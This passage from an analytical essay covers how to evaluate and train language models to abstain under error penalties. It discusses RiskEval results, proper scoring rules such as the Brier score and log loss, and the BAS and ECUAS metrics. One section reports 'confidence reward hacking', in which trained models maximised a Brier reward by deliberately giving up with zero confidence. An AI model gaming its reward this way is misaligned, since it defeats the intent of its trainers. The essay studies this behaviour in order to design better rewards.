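The four models in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more often as Kalai and colleagues raised the stated threshold. But without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested penalties up to 100 and found that models adjusted much less.

RiskEval, the test by Wang and colleagues, covers ten models and three sets of questions: Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). It uses all of GPQA Diamond and a fixed sample of 128 questions from each of the others. The prompt gives the scoring rule with the value of λ, then asks for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence, and the model can reply "ABSTAIN". It does not state the threshold that follows from λ. A second call to a language model extracts the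 answer and the confidence from the reply, and a third marks the answer right or wrong.

Wang and colleagues then compare each model's choice to answer or abstain with the choice the threshold rule would make, given the model's stated confidence. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the two agree. Regret is the expected utility lost when they disagree. Suppose λ is 9, so the threshold is 0.9, and a model answers with a stated confidence of 0.6. At that confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points and abstaining scores 0, so the regret is 3. Wang and colleagues divide the regret by 1 + λ to get a normalized regret of 0.3, which is the distance between the confidence and the threshold.

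Both measures assume that the stated confidence is correct. A system that answered all 100 questions in the example at λ = 3 and reported method A's confidences would have perfect policy consistency and zero regret, since all its confidences exceed 0.75, but it would lose 20 points. Overconfidence therefore makes a model look better on these two measures, and the harm appears only in the utility it earns.

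As the penalty rose, the models kept answering nearly everything. Their average stated confidence hardly changed either, as it should, because the penalty for an error doesn't affect whether an answer is right. The next table gives Wang and colleagues' results for Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and more. Like the regret, the utilities are divided by 1 + λ, so that a right answer counts 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. The last column gives the utility each model would have had if the threshold rule had been applied to its stated confidence to choose which answers to release.

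| Model | Mean stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized regret | Utility, own decisions | Utility, threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.403 | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | 0.619 | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.256 | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.192 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 0.148 | 0.059 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
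| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.772 | 0.274 | 0.135 | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.847 | 0.181 | 0.097 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.875 | 0.373 | 0.069 | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 0.761 | 0.119 | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.935 | 0.492 | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The threshold rule raised utility for all ten models, by 0.31 to 0.69. Wang and colleagues conclude that the confidences are often useful and that the models fail to act on them. The second conclusion is well supported. GPT-5-nano typically stated a confidence of 0.5, so with a threshold above 0.9 it should have abstained on nearly every question, but it went against the rule on about four in five.

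The first half is doubtful, because every figure in the last column is below zero. A program that replied "ABSTAIN" to every question would have scored 0 and beaten all ten models, even when the rule decided which of their answers to withhold. At high penalties, using any of these confidence scores is therefore worse than always abstaining. GPT-5-nano comes closest to zero because its stated confidences are low, so the rule withholds almost all its answers.

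A negative score under the rule means that the released answers were right less often than the threshold requires. Gemini 2.5 Flash falls far short. A wrong answer loses less than 1 point on this scale, so a utility of −0.462 is possible only if, on average, at least 46% of all the questions ended in a wrong answer with a stated confidence above the threshold, which was never lower than 0.91. The models answer even when their stated confidence is below the threshold, and their stated confidence is also far too high.

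Recalibration might fix the second fault for some of the models. Wang and colleagues report the average accuracy as they discard the least confident answers step by step, which equals overall accuracy when the confidences carry no information. For Gemini 3 Flash this average is 0.533, compared with an overall accuracy of roughly 40%, so its confidences sort the answers to some extent. For GPT-4.1-mini it is 0.049, slightly below the model's overall accuracy, so no adjustment that keeps the confidences in the same order could help.

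Results were better on easier questions. On GPQA Diamond at the same high penalties, the threshold rule brought three models just above zero (Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini at 0.007, DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking at 0.002). On the school mathematics problems, nine of the ten models scored above zero with or without the rule. The rule slightly lowered the score of GPT-5-nano, whose average stated confidence was 0.81 although it got nearly all of these problems right.

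RiskEval's prompt asks for a "best answer", which may discourage abstaining. Wang and colleagues tried a second prompt that tells the model to use its confidence to decide and to abstain if it isn't confident enough, but the results barely changed. They also concede that the confidence a model states may differ from whatever internal estimate guides its decision to answer. This could explain low policy consistency but not the utilities, which depend only on whether the model answered and whether it was right.

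It is less clear how far the finding extends to other models. The ten models tested all date from 2025, and many are small or cheap versions of their family. The four models that did abstain more in the SimpleQA experiment were their makers' larger ones, and they were answering different questions. One experiment described the rule as a credit for abstaining and the other as a penalty for errors, but that probably matters little, since a small test by Kalai and colleagues suggested that the two wordings give similar results. In both experiments the models answered too often, which is the result that matters most to a user with a high penalty.

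### Training with penalties

Training might produce the right amount of abstention if instructions don't. After learning to predict text, most models go through reinforcement learning, in which they produce answers and a program rewards the good ones. A figure that Kalai and colleagues reprint from OpenAI shows that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before this stage and much less so after it. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, it favors guessing over abstaining, as an accuracy benchmark does.

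The simplest fix is to penalize errors in the reward. TruthRL (2025) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This is the points scheme with λ = 1, and it teaches a model to abstain when its chance of being right is below one half. A user with a different penalty would need a different model, or one trained with a reward that also scores stated confidence.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares rewards of the second kind, which depend on both the model's answer and its stated confidence c. One of these, the Brier score, subtracts (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one, so honest confidences score best. But a model can get the maximum reward of zero on every question by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. The researchers call this confidence reward hacking.

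Adding a point for a right answer removes the incentive to give up, which scores zero, if the weight k on the Brier penalty is small enough. A model that has probability p of being right and reports p as its confidence scores p − k·p(1 − p) on average. With k = 1 this is p², which is never negative, so trying scores at least as well as giving up. With k = 2 it is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between zero and one half, so the model scores higher by giving up on those questions.

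The researchers trained Qwen 2.5, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on several sets of questions. One of them, a modified version of HotpotQA, asks questions about supplied documents after the researchers have removed two of the documents at random, so some questions lack the information they need. The accuracy after training was:

| Reward | For a right answer | For a wrong answer | Easy | Medium | Hard |
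|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier, k = 1 | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier, k = 2 | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier alone | −(1 − c)² | −c² | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With k = 2, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as the algebra predicts. Some of the trained models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On one set of mathematics problems, though, the same reward left accuracy almost unchanged, and on another it drove accuracy to nearly zero.

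These hackable rewards implicitly set a penalty for wrong answers that nobody chose. Giving up earns 0, the same as abstaining, and with k = 2 the model does better to give up when its probability of being correct is below 0.5, which is the policy for λ = 1. With a reward based on the logarithm of the confidence, the model does better to give up below about 0.65, which corresponds to λ = 1.8. A user whose own penalty matches the implicit one loses nothing, since they would have withheld those answers anyway, but a user with a lower penalty loses answers they would have wanted to see. If the model had tried and reported a confidence of 0.3, both users could have applied their own thresholds.

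Rewards without this defect gave much better calibrated confidences and usually kept accuracy within a point or two of correctness-only training. The researchers prove that averaging the penalty of Kalai and colleagues over many thresholds, with any non-negative weights, gives such a reward. The experiments cover only three small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, so they are better evidence about the incentives than about how the same training would affect a leading model.

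### Is the penalty arbitrary, and will models abstain too much?

Any single penalty in a benchmark is arbitrary, since the right one depends on the question and the user. Kalai and colleagues accept this. They say that a penalty based on real harms would be ideal but impractical, and that stating the penalty makes the grading fair even if an evaluator picks it at random, because test-takers know it in advance. Testing at several penalties avoids favouring one kind of user.

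Stating the scoring rule answers the complaint about fairness better than the one about relevance. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it must be, as Kalai and colleagues point out, so in ordinary use the model has to judge how serious an error would be. A model could do well whenever the rule is stated and still be no more cautious about a drug dose than about a film. Testing that judgment would require questions that don't state the rule, each with a hidden penalty that someone has set to suit it.

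A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining so often that it is not useful. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the 2025 paper, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. The paper gives the example of a system that has a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but hardly anyone would want to use it. With a high penalty for wrong answers, it would still rank above all ten models in RiskEval on Humanity's Last Exam.

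Including a penalty of zero among the settings fixes this. A model that never answers scores 0 there, while the four models in the SimpleQA experiment scored between 46 and 71 when instructed to guess. The zero setting also helps show whether a model abstains because it doesn't know the answer or because it is cautious. GPT-5-mini trails o4-mini on SimpleQA when the questions don't mention scoring but overtakes it when both are instructed to guess, so GPT-5-mini had abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly. Moderate penalties can still make a model abstain too often, because these benchmarks don't penalize abstention. A user who loses something each time the system declines to answer has a lower confidence threshold than the stated one, so a model that follows the benchmark will withhold answers this user would have wanted.

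High penalties also make labelling mistakes distort scores more. Several of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use a language model as the grader, and it sometimes accepts a confident wrong answer. Each such mistake adds one point under plain accuracy but ten at λ = 9, because the answer gains one point instead of losing nine. Method B's top group, with 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, scores 0 at that penalty. If the grader accepts one of the five wrong answers, the group scores 10 and its answers appear to be worth showing.

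## Proper scoring rules as averages over many possible costs

A benchmark with a stated penalty shows how well a model serves users who have that penalty. Someone who publishes a confidence score for general use often can't name one penalty, because the same score may be used in a pub quiz and in a pharmacy. They can instead calculate the cost of the decisions at every possible penalty and average the results. The Brier score and log loss, both from the early 1950s, are averages of this kind that weight the penalties differently.

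Both are proper scoring rules. A scoring rule computes a loss from a reported probability and the actual outcome. It is proper if reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher one. Ferrer and Ramos trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, who wanted to judge weather forecasts.

Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the loss is the absolute difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, reporting 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Reporting 1 has an expected loss of 0.30, so this rule gives a better score to overstated confidence.

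### The cost of the best decision

Any decision with known costs gives a proper scoring rule. Suppose a user has a list of possible actions, each with a known cost under each outcome. Given a probability q, the user works out the expected cost of every action as if q were true and takes the action with the lowest expected cost. The loss for reporting q is the cost of that action under the outcome that occurs.

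Suppose the true probability is p. If the report is p, the user takes the action with the lowest expected cost under p. Any other report leads to the same action or to one whose expected cost under p is at least as high, so no report beats p and the rule is proper. Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, remark that this follows almost immediately from the user's optimization and that the literature usually mentions it only in passing.

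For the decision to release or withhold an answer, we can take the costs that Flores and colleagues use to measure regret, which are t for releasing a wrong answer and 1 − t for withholding a right one. Suppose t = 0.75 and an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. If the report is an honest 0.6, the user withholds the answer, at an expected cost of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If the report is 0.8, the user releases it, at an expected cost of 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30.

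A report of 0.1 also makes the user withhold the answer, so the cost is again 0.15. The rule for a single threshold is therefore proper but not strictly proper, since it assigns the same cost to any two reports on the same side of the threshold.

### Adding up the thresholds

A user with threshold t releases an answer of confidence s when t is at most s. A wrong answer therefore costs t at every threshold up to s and nothing above it, while a right answer costs 1 − t at every threshold above s and nothing below. If w(t) is the cost weighting, meaning the non-negative weight an evaluator gives to threshold t, the total loss is

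for a wrong answer: ∫ t·w(t) dt, from 0 to s

for a right answer: ∫ (1 − t)·w(t) dt, from s to 1

This total is proper because reporting the true probability minimizes the expected cost at every threshold. It is strictly proper if w is positive everywhere. Reporting q when the true probability is p leads to the wrong decision at each threshold t between p and q, and each wrong decision has an expected cost |t − p| higher than the right one.

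Conversely, under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no outcome is a cost-weighted average of this form, a result cited in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026). According to Flores and colleagues, Shuford and co-authors first wrote proper scoring rules as integrals in 1966, Savage interpreted the variable of integration as a rate of substitution in 1971, and Schervish recognized in 1989 that the integral runs over yes-or-no decisions with different cost ratios.

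Setting w(t) = 2 gives the Brier score. The integral of 2t from 0 to s is s², which is the loss for a wrong answer, and the integral of 2(1 − t) from s to 1 is (1 − s)², the loss for a right one. The Brier score is thus twice the plain average of the regret over all thresholds. (Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of two in their version of this theorem, which doesn't affect any ranking.)

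Setting w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)) gives log loss. In the first integral, the t cancels, leaving ∫ 1/(1 − t) dt = −ln(1 − s) for a wrong answer. In the second, the 1 − t cancels, leaving ∫ 1/t dt = −ln s for a right answer.

The Brier score corresponds to users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of them have a penalty λ below 1, 40% have one between 1 and 9, and 10% have one above 9. Only 1% have a penalty above 99. Log loss gives the same weight to every tenfold increase in the penalty, so the ranges from 0.01 to 0.1, from 1 to 10 and from 100 to 1,000 all count equally. There are infinitely many such ranges in both directions, so the total weight is infinite and no real group of users could have this distribution. A single wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 also makes the log loss infinite.

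Whether a metric treats all users equally depends on the units in which costs are measured. Ferrer and Ramos set the cost of a released error at 1/(1 − t) and the cost of a withheld right answer at 1/t. The ratio between the two costs is the same as before, so every user makes the same decisions, but a released error at t = 0.99 now costs 100 instead of 0.99. In these units, an even weighting over thresholds gives log loss, and the Brier score needs a weighting proportional to t(1 − t), which gives less weight to extreme thresholds.

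### The example under both scores

Method A's Brier score at face value is 0.259, the average squared error over its 100 answers. Among the 50 answers with a confidence of 0.99, the 48 right ones add 0.0001 each and the two wrong ones add 0.9801 each, for a total of 1.97. The 0.95 group adds 11.78 and the 0.90 group adds 12.20. The last column of the table shows a score with no information, which gives every answer the overall accuracy of 0.70.

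| | A at face value | B | A recalibrated | 0.70 for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.259 | 0.170 | 0.130 | 0.210 |
| Log loss | 0.846 | 0.509 | 0.402 | 0.611 |
| Points at λ = 3 | −20 | 30 | 42 | 0 |

The columns rank in the same order in all three rows, with recalibrated A first and A at face value last. Ferrer and Ramos recommend dividing a proper score by that of the uninformative system to make it easier to read. This gives Brier scores of 1.24 for A at face value, 0.81 for B and 0.62 for recalibrated A. A value above 1 means that, on average over the weighting, the user would do better to ignore the uncertainty score or recalibrate it.

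The agreement with the points at λ = 3 is partly luck. Thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties from 1 to 9, account for 0.080 of the 0.089 gap between A and B. Below 0.5 both methods release every answer, so the gap in Brier score does not apply to users with penalties under 1. Between 0.95 and 0.96 the order reverses, as it did at λ = 20, where A at face value earned 8 points and B none. That range is too narrow to visibly affect the Brier score, so the score would mislead an evaluator whose users all had penalties between 19 and 24.

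Recalibrated A, by contrast, has a cost no higher than B's at any threshold, so every proper scoring rule, whatever its weighting, ranks it ahead of B or level with it. The choice of weighting can change the ranking only when each method has the lower cost for some users. Plotting each method's regret against the threshold, as a software package by Flores and colleagues does, shows whether this is so.

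### Splitting a proper score in two

If a group of answers all have confidence s and a fraction r of them are right, the group's Brier score is (s − r)² + r(1 − r). The first term measures calibration, and recalibration removes it by changing s to r. The second term measures discrimination and does not depend on s. It is small when nearly all of the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

For method A at face value, the calibration part is 0.129 and the discrimination part is 0.130, so about half of its loss can be fixed by recalibration. For B, the calibration part is zero and the discrimination part is 0.170. Splitting the loss this way resolves the conflict between ECE and AUROC over the two methods, because the two parts are in the same units and add up to a total that a user can compare, whereas an ECE of 0.26 and an AUROC of 0.855 can't be added.

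ECE can't be the calibration part of any such split. It averages the size of the gap between s and r, whereas the calibration part of the Brier score averages the squared gap. Ferrer and Ramos prove that no proper scoring rule has the absolute gap as its calibration part.

The split is harder to compute for real scores because nearly every answer may have its own confidence. Each group then contains one answer, which is either right or wrong, so r is 1 or 0 and the discrimination part is zero for every method. An evaluator has to estimate r from answers with similar confidence, and the result depends on how they estimate it. Ferrer and Ramos propose fitting a recalibration step on separate labelled answers, applying it to the test answers, and measuring how far the proper score falls, which they call the calibration loss. ECE usually estimates r from bins of the same answers it tests, which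 can overstate the error if the bins are small and understate it if they fit the data badly.

Platt scaling, a standard method, is a simple way to recalibrate. It turns each confidence into log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), multiplies them by one number and adds another. Multiplying method A's log-odds by 1.78 and subtracting 5 turns 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 into 0.96, 0.56 and 0.25, almost exactly the observed shares. Temperature scaling, a popular variant that only multiplies, wouldn't work here because it can't move a confidence from one side of 0.5 to the other, and the confidence of A's weakest group has to drop from 0.90 to 0.25.

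For yes-or-no outcomes, an algorithm called pool-adjacent-violators finds the best possible recalibration that keeps the answers in order. Ferrer and Ramos note that the same recalibration is optimal for every proper scoring rule. In the example it gives the observed shares of 0.96, 0.57 and 0.25, so 0.130 is the lowest Brier score that method A could reach on these answers without reordering them. A score from this algorithm makes a method look better than it is, because the recalibration has been fitted to the test answers and would do less well on new ones.

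### Should evaluators report calibration at all?

Ferrer and Ramos think calibration error should be used to diagnose a system, not to rank it. They compare it to the learning curves that developers use to detect overfitting. A large calibration loss is a sign that the system needs a recalibration step. They see no practical use for calibration error once the system can no longer be changed.

Their main argument is that ranking by calibration error creates conflicts it can't resolve. If one system has the lower calibration error and another makes fewer mistakes, a buyer who sees only those two measures doesn't know which to choose. The total of a proper score settles the choice for a given weighting of costs.

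They illustrate this with 100,000 simulated cases. One classifier is overconfident because they doubled the logarithms of its probabilities before rescaling them. Another is perfectly calibrated but works from noisier data. The two have the same log loss, but the overconfident one has the better Brier score, so someone who has decided the Brier weighting suits their problem has no reason to prefer the calibrated classifier.

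This argument is right about choosing between finished systems, but many readers of a published comparison can still change the system, and they need both parts of the score. Method A at face value has the worst total Brier score, worse even than a score with no information. A reader who saw only the total would discard it, although it is the best method after a two-parameter correction. Flores and colleagues report a case in which the split explains a conflict between measures. On breast cancer prediction data, a model built with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, ranked patients slightly worse than logistic regression did but had a lower log loss. The split showed that the XGBoost model was much better calibrated.

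Recalibration also may not last. Ferrer and Ramos mention evidence that changes in the data harm calibration more than discrimination. A team that moves a question-answering system from trivia to law should expect its recalibrated confidences to drift before its ranking does, and can detect this only by measuring calibration again on legal questions. Schneider and colleagues criticize ECE as a measure of quality even more strongly than Ferrer and Ramos do, but they still recommend reporting it as a supplement to other metrics.

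### Which costs belong in the average?

In 2017 Assel and co-authors argued that the Brier score does not measure the clinical usefulness of a prediction model. As Flores and colleagues summarize the argument, the score averages over all thresholds, including many that no clinician would consider. A doctor might order a lymph node biopsy at a risk of 5%, 10% or 20%, but would never wait for a risk of 90%. Assel and co-authors therefore preferred to compare models by net benefit at a few plausible thresholds.

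Flores and colleagues accept the complaint about implausible thresholds but not the conclusion that proper scoring rules are unsuitable. Their answer is to average the regret only over the plausible range, from a to b. For the Brier score this takes four steps:

1. Raise every confidence below a to a, and lower every confidence above b to b.
2. Compute the Brier score of the results.
3. Subtract the Brier score that perfect predictions (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one) would get after the same treatment.
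4. Divide by 2(b − a).

In the example, a medical service might expect penalties between 3 and 19, which give thresholds from 0.75 to 0.95. The average regret over this range is 0.221 for A used at face value, 0.077 for B and 0.050 for recalibrated A. A trivia service with penalties between 0 and 1 has thresholds from 0 to 0.5, and the average regrets are 0.075, 0.075 and 0.063, in the same order. A and B tie because they lead to identical decisions for these users, although their Brier scores over the full range differ widely.

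The bounded score is proper but not strictly proper. If users' confidence thresholds range from 0.75 to 0.95, a confidence of 0.1 scores the same as one of 0.7, since every user withholds both answers. This is harmless as long as the range is right, but a new user with a penalty of 1 would rely on confidences that the bounded score has not tested.

Flores and colleagues repeated the analysis of Assel and co-authors with bounded scores, and the rankings closely matched those by net benefit at the 5% threshold. They then looked at tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer but has side effects. An older standard recommends it above a risk of 1.66%, and the US Preventive Services Task Force now uses 3%. These thresholds imply that missing a future cancer is about 32 to 59 times as bad as treating a woman who didn't need it.

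The comparison covered two logistic regression models, an ordinary XGBoost model, and an XGBoost model adjusted during training to work at a threshold of 2%. Over all thresholds the adjusted model was the worst, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3% it was the best, with a bounded Brier score of 0.000545 against 0.000662. A hospital that chose by the ordinary Brier score would therefore have rejected the best model for its patients. This is one dataset, but the range came from published guidelines and the ranking held when the range was changed moderately, so the result doesn't seem to come from choosing convenient bounds.

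When the range of costs is unknown, an evaluator needs a default weighting, and experts disagree about which to use. Ferrer and Ramos recommend log loss and warn against the Brier score for high-stakes uses because it gives little weight to errors at extreme confidences. Schneider and colleagues call the weightings behind log loss, the Brier score and accuracy "pathological". They say log loss puts unbounded weight on cases where one kind of error has almost no cost. Uncertainty scores are least needed in those cases because a trivial policy, such as always abstaining, is good enough.

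A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99999 has a log loss of 11.5, of which 4.6 comes from thresholds up to 0.99 and 6.9 from thresholds above it. So 60% of the loss represents users with penalties greater than 99. Spread over 100 answers, this one error adds 0.115 to the average log loss, which is more than the gap between B and recalibrated A. The same error could add at most 0.01 to the average Brier score. This large an effect on log loss is appropriate if some users have penalties in the thousands. An ordinary chatbot has no such users, so one answer could decide a comparison because of penalties that don't apply.

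### Decision-alignment

Schneider and colleagues call a metric decision-aligned with a family of decisions if, for some fixed weighting of costs, it always ranks predictions in the same order as their weighted average utility, including ties. Log loss, the Brier score and accuracy meet this condition for decisions to release or withhold. For accuracy, all of the weight is at t = 0.5.

ECE fails because the same helpful change can improve or worsen it, depending on the confidence of an unrelated answer. Suppose a group covering confidences from 0.4 to 0.6 contains one right answer and one wrong answer. Raising the right answer's confidence from 0.45 to 0.55 can only help users, since those with thresholds in between will now see it. If the wrong answer has a confidence of 0.45, the group's average confidence rises from 0.45 to 0.50, which equals the share of right answers, and ECE improves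 from 0.05 to 0. If the wrong answer has a confidence of 0.55, the average rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and ECE worsens from 0 to 0.05.

When decisions are independent, their utilities add up, so whether changing one prediction helps or hurts doesn't depend on the other predictions. Schneider and colleagues prove that a metric without this property can't be decision-aligned with independent decisions. This rules out ECE and ranking measures such as AUROC, whose cost weighting depends on the model's own scores. None of the standard metrics they examined is aligned with choosing a fixed number of items from the top of a list.

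Schneider and colleagues propose prior-weighted utility metrics, which make the weighting explicit. The evaluator chooses a type of decision, specifies a probability distribution over its costs, and averages the utility over that distribution. For yes-or-no decisions, they use a Beta(2, 10) distribution, which peaks where a missed case costs nine times as much as a false alarm. At its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, a missed case costs 29, 5.8 and 1.7 times as much as a false alarm. They advise evaluators to check that the percentiles of their chosen distribution describe plausible users, and to repeat the comparison with a shifted distribution. They advise against tuning the distribution on labelled data, because that would confuse the costs people face with the costs that make a particular model look good.

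For a system that answers questions, releasing a wrong answer is usually the worse mistake, so the mirror image, Beta(10, 2), is more suitable. It peaks at a threshold of 0.9, and its percentiles correspond to penalties of 1.7, 5.8 and 29. Under this weighting, the average regret is 0.196 for A at face value, 0.077 for B and 0.053 for recalibrated A, so the ranking is again unchanged.

Schneider and colleagues tested whether their metrics predict usefulness better than the standard ones. They trained ten kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to neural networks, on five public datasets and ranked them by each metric and by the utility of their decisions. The table gives the median agreement between each metric's ranking and the utility ranking over 100 repetitions, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders).

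| Dataset | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Prior-weighted metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Ionosphere | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Mushroom | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Sonar | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The prior-weighted metric performs best every time, but the test favours it because Schneider and colleagues drew the decision costs from the same distribution that the metric uses. The Brier score and log loss perform fairly well despite their supposedly pathological weightings, and mostly much better than ECE. When the researchers drew the costs from other distributions, with peaks at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 instead of 0.1, the prior-weighted metric's agreement fell slightly, but it remained among the best.

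Schneider and colleagues also tested decisions with costs from real markets. On two sets of credit applications, where the cost of a default depended on the size of each customer's loan, the prior-weighted metric for yes-or-no decisions agreed best with the lender's returns, even though its assumed distribution of costs was a poor match for one of the sets. The result was much weaker for a wind farm deciding how much electricity to offer a day ahead. The two prior-weighted metrics had the highest median agreement, but it was only 0.16, and both ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile included zero. Describing this alignment as stable and positive, as they do, is too generous. None of these experiments used language models.

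### Learning the weighting from results

Sometimes nobody can specify the costs, but the consequences of past decisions are on record. Shahroudi and colleagues propose using such records to train a neural network. The network weights a proper scoring rule so that its scores match the results of the task that uses the forecasts. The learned score can then stand in for the task when running it would be slow or expensive.

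Their work concerns forecasts of quantities, such as how many umbrellas a shop will sell, so the weighting applies to the quantity and not to the threshold. It starts from the continuous ranked probability score, which takes the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below each possible value, computes the Brier score for each of these probabilities, and adds up the results. A weighting might count values near the shop's stock level more heavily, since errors there lead to lost sales.

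Adjusting a score with a flexible neural network could easily make it improper. Shahroudi and colleagues consider two adjustments, stretching the scale on which the quantity is measured and transforming the final loss. They prove that the score stays proper only if the stretching is reversible and applies equally to forecast and outcome, and the loss is changed only by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. If the score and the task's own loss are both weighted averages of the same yes-or-no loss, with positive weights, some stretching makes them agree perfectly.

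In other cases no such adjustment can work. For example, if a forecast spreads its probability evenly between 0 and 1, the logarithmic score is zero whatever the outcome, while the continuous ranked probability score varies with the outcome, so no transformation of the logarithmic score can reproduce it. Learning a weighting therefore requires starting from a scoring rule of roughly the right form. Shahroudi and colleagues report experiments on synthetic and real data, all on forecasting a single quantity.

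To apply the idea to a language model's answers, an operator would have to estimate w(t) from logs of what users did with the answers and what it cost them. These logs would not include what would have happened if the system had released the answers it withheld. To estimate the cost of withholding, the operator would have to release some low-confidence answers on purpose or have people check them.

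## Single scores for a system that may answer or abstain: BAS and ECUAS

Log loss and the Brier score rate the confidence attached to an answer, but the user also receives the answer. Suppose one model is right 40% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.40, and another is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 0.60. Both have a Brier score of 0.24 and a log loss of 0.673, although the second model is plainly more useful. The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), from April 2026, and a family of metrics called ECUAS (expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems), from May 2026, assess the answers as well as the confidences. Both average the result of the answer-or-abstain decision over many possible costs. The first model has a BAS of 0.09 and the second 0.23.

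### BAS: averaging points over thresholds

BAS uses the points scheme, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only users whose threshold t is at most s see an answer of confidence s, and a wrong one costs them λ = t/(1 − t), so the average points are:

for a right answer: ∫ 1 dt, from 0 to s, which is s

for a wrong answer: −∫ t/(1 − t) dt, from 0 to s, which is s + ln(1 − s)

The second result follows because t/(1 − t) equals 1/(1 − t) − 1. The BAS of a system is the mean over its answers. A system that always abstains scores 0, and one that is always right and fully confident scores 1. The score has no lower limit, and a wrong answer scores −0.19 at a confidence of 0.5, −1.40 at 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99.

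*BAS* proves that a model gets the highest expected score when its stated confidence equals its probability of being right. An answer with confidence s and probability p of being right scores s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s) on average. The derivative with respect to s is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero only at s = p, and the curve bends downward everywhere, so this point is the maximum. The highest possible average score is therefore p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0.67 when p is 0.9, 0.15 when p is 0.5 and 0.02 when p is 0.2. A model that is usually wrong can't have a high BAS, however good its confidences are.

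### ECUAS: averaging Chow's cost

Estienne and colleagues start from Chow's cost instead. If u = 1 − s is the stated probability of error, the user abstains, at a cost of γ, when γ is below u and accepts the answer otherwise. They average the cost over γ with weight (n + 1)γ^(n−1), where n is a number the evaluator chooses. For open-ended questions, which have no fixed list of possible answers, they treat the number of answers as unlimited, so γ runs from 0 to 1. A right answer then costs

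u^(n+1)

and a wrong one costs this plus a further amount:

for n = 0: −ln u

for n above 0: ((n + 1)/n) × (1 − u^n)

A lower score is better. The value of n determines which users count most. Since γ = 1/(1 + λ), a large n puts nearly all the weight on rejection costs close to 1, which belong to users who hardly mind errors. At n = 128 the metric is almost the same as the error rate. At n = 0 the weight is 1/γ, which is largest for users with very high penalties. Estienne and colleagues recommend this setting when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

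### The two metrics are nearly the same

Setting n = 0 gives a cost of 1 − s for a right answer and 1 − s − ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. These are exactly 1 minus the BAS values, so

ECUAS_0 = 1 − BAS

Setting n = 1 gives (1 − s)² for a right answer. For a wrong one it gives (1 − s)² + 2s, which is 1 + s². The Brier score for the same two cases is (1 − s)² and s², so

ECUAS_1 = error rate + Brier score

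Neither paper states these identities, but the published figures support the second. Estienne and colleagues report error rates, Brier scores and ECUAS_1 for 21 combinations of model and scoring method on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. In all 21, the error rate and Brier score add up to ECUAS_1, within a rounding error of 0.001.

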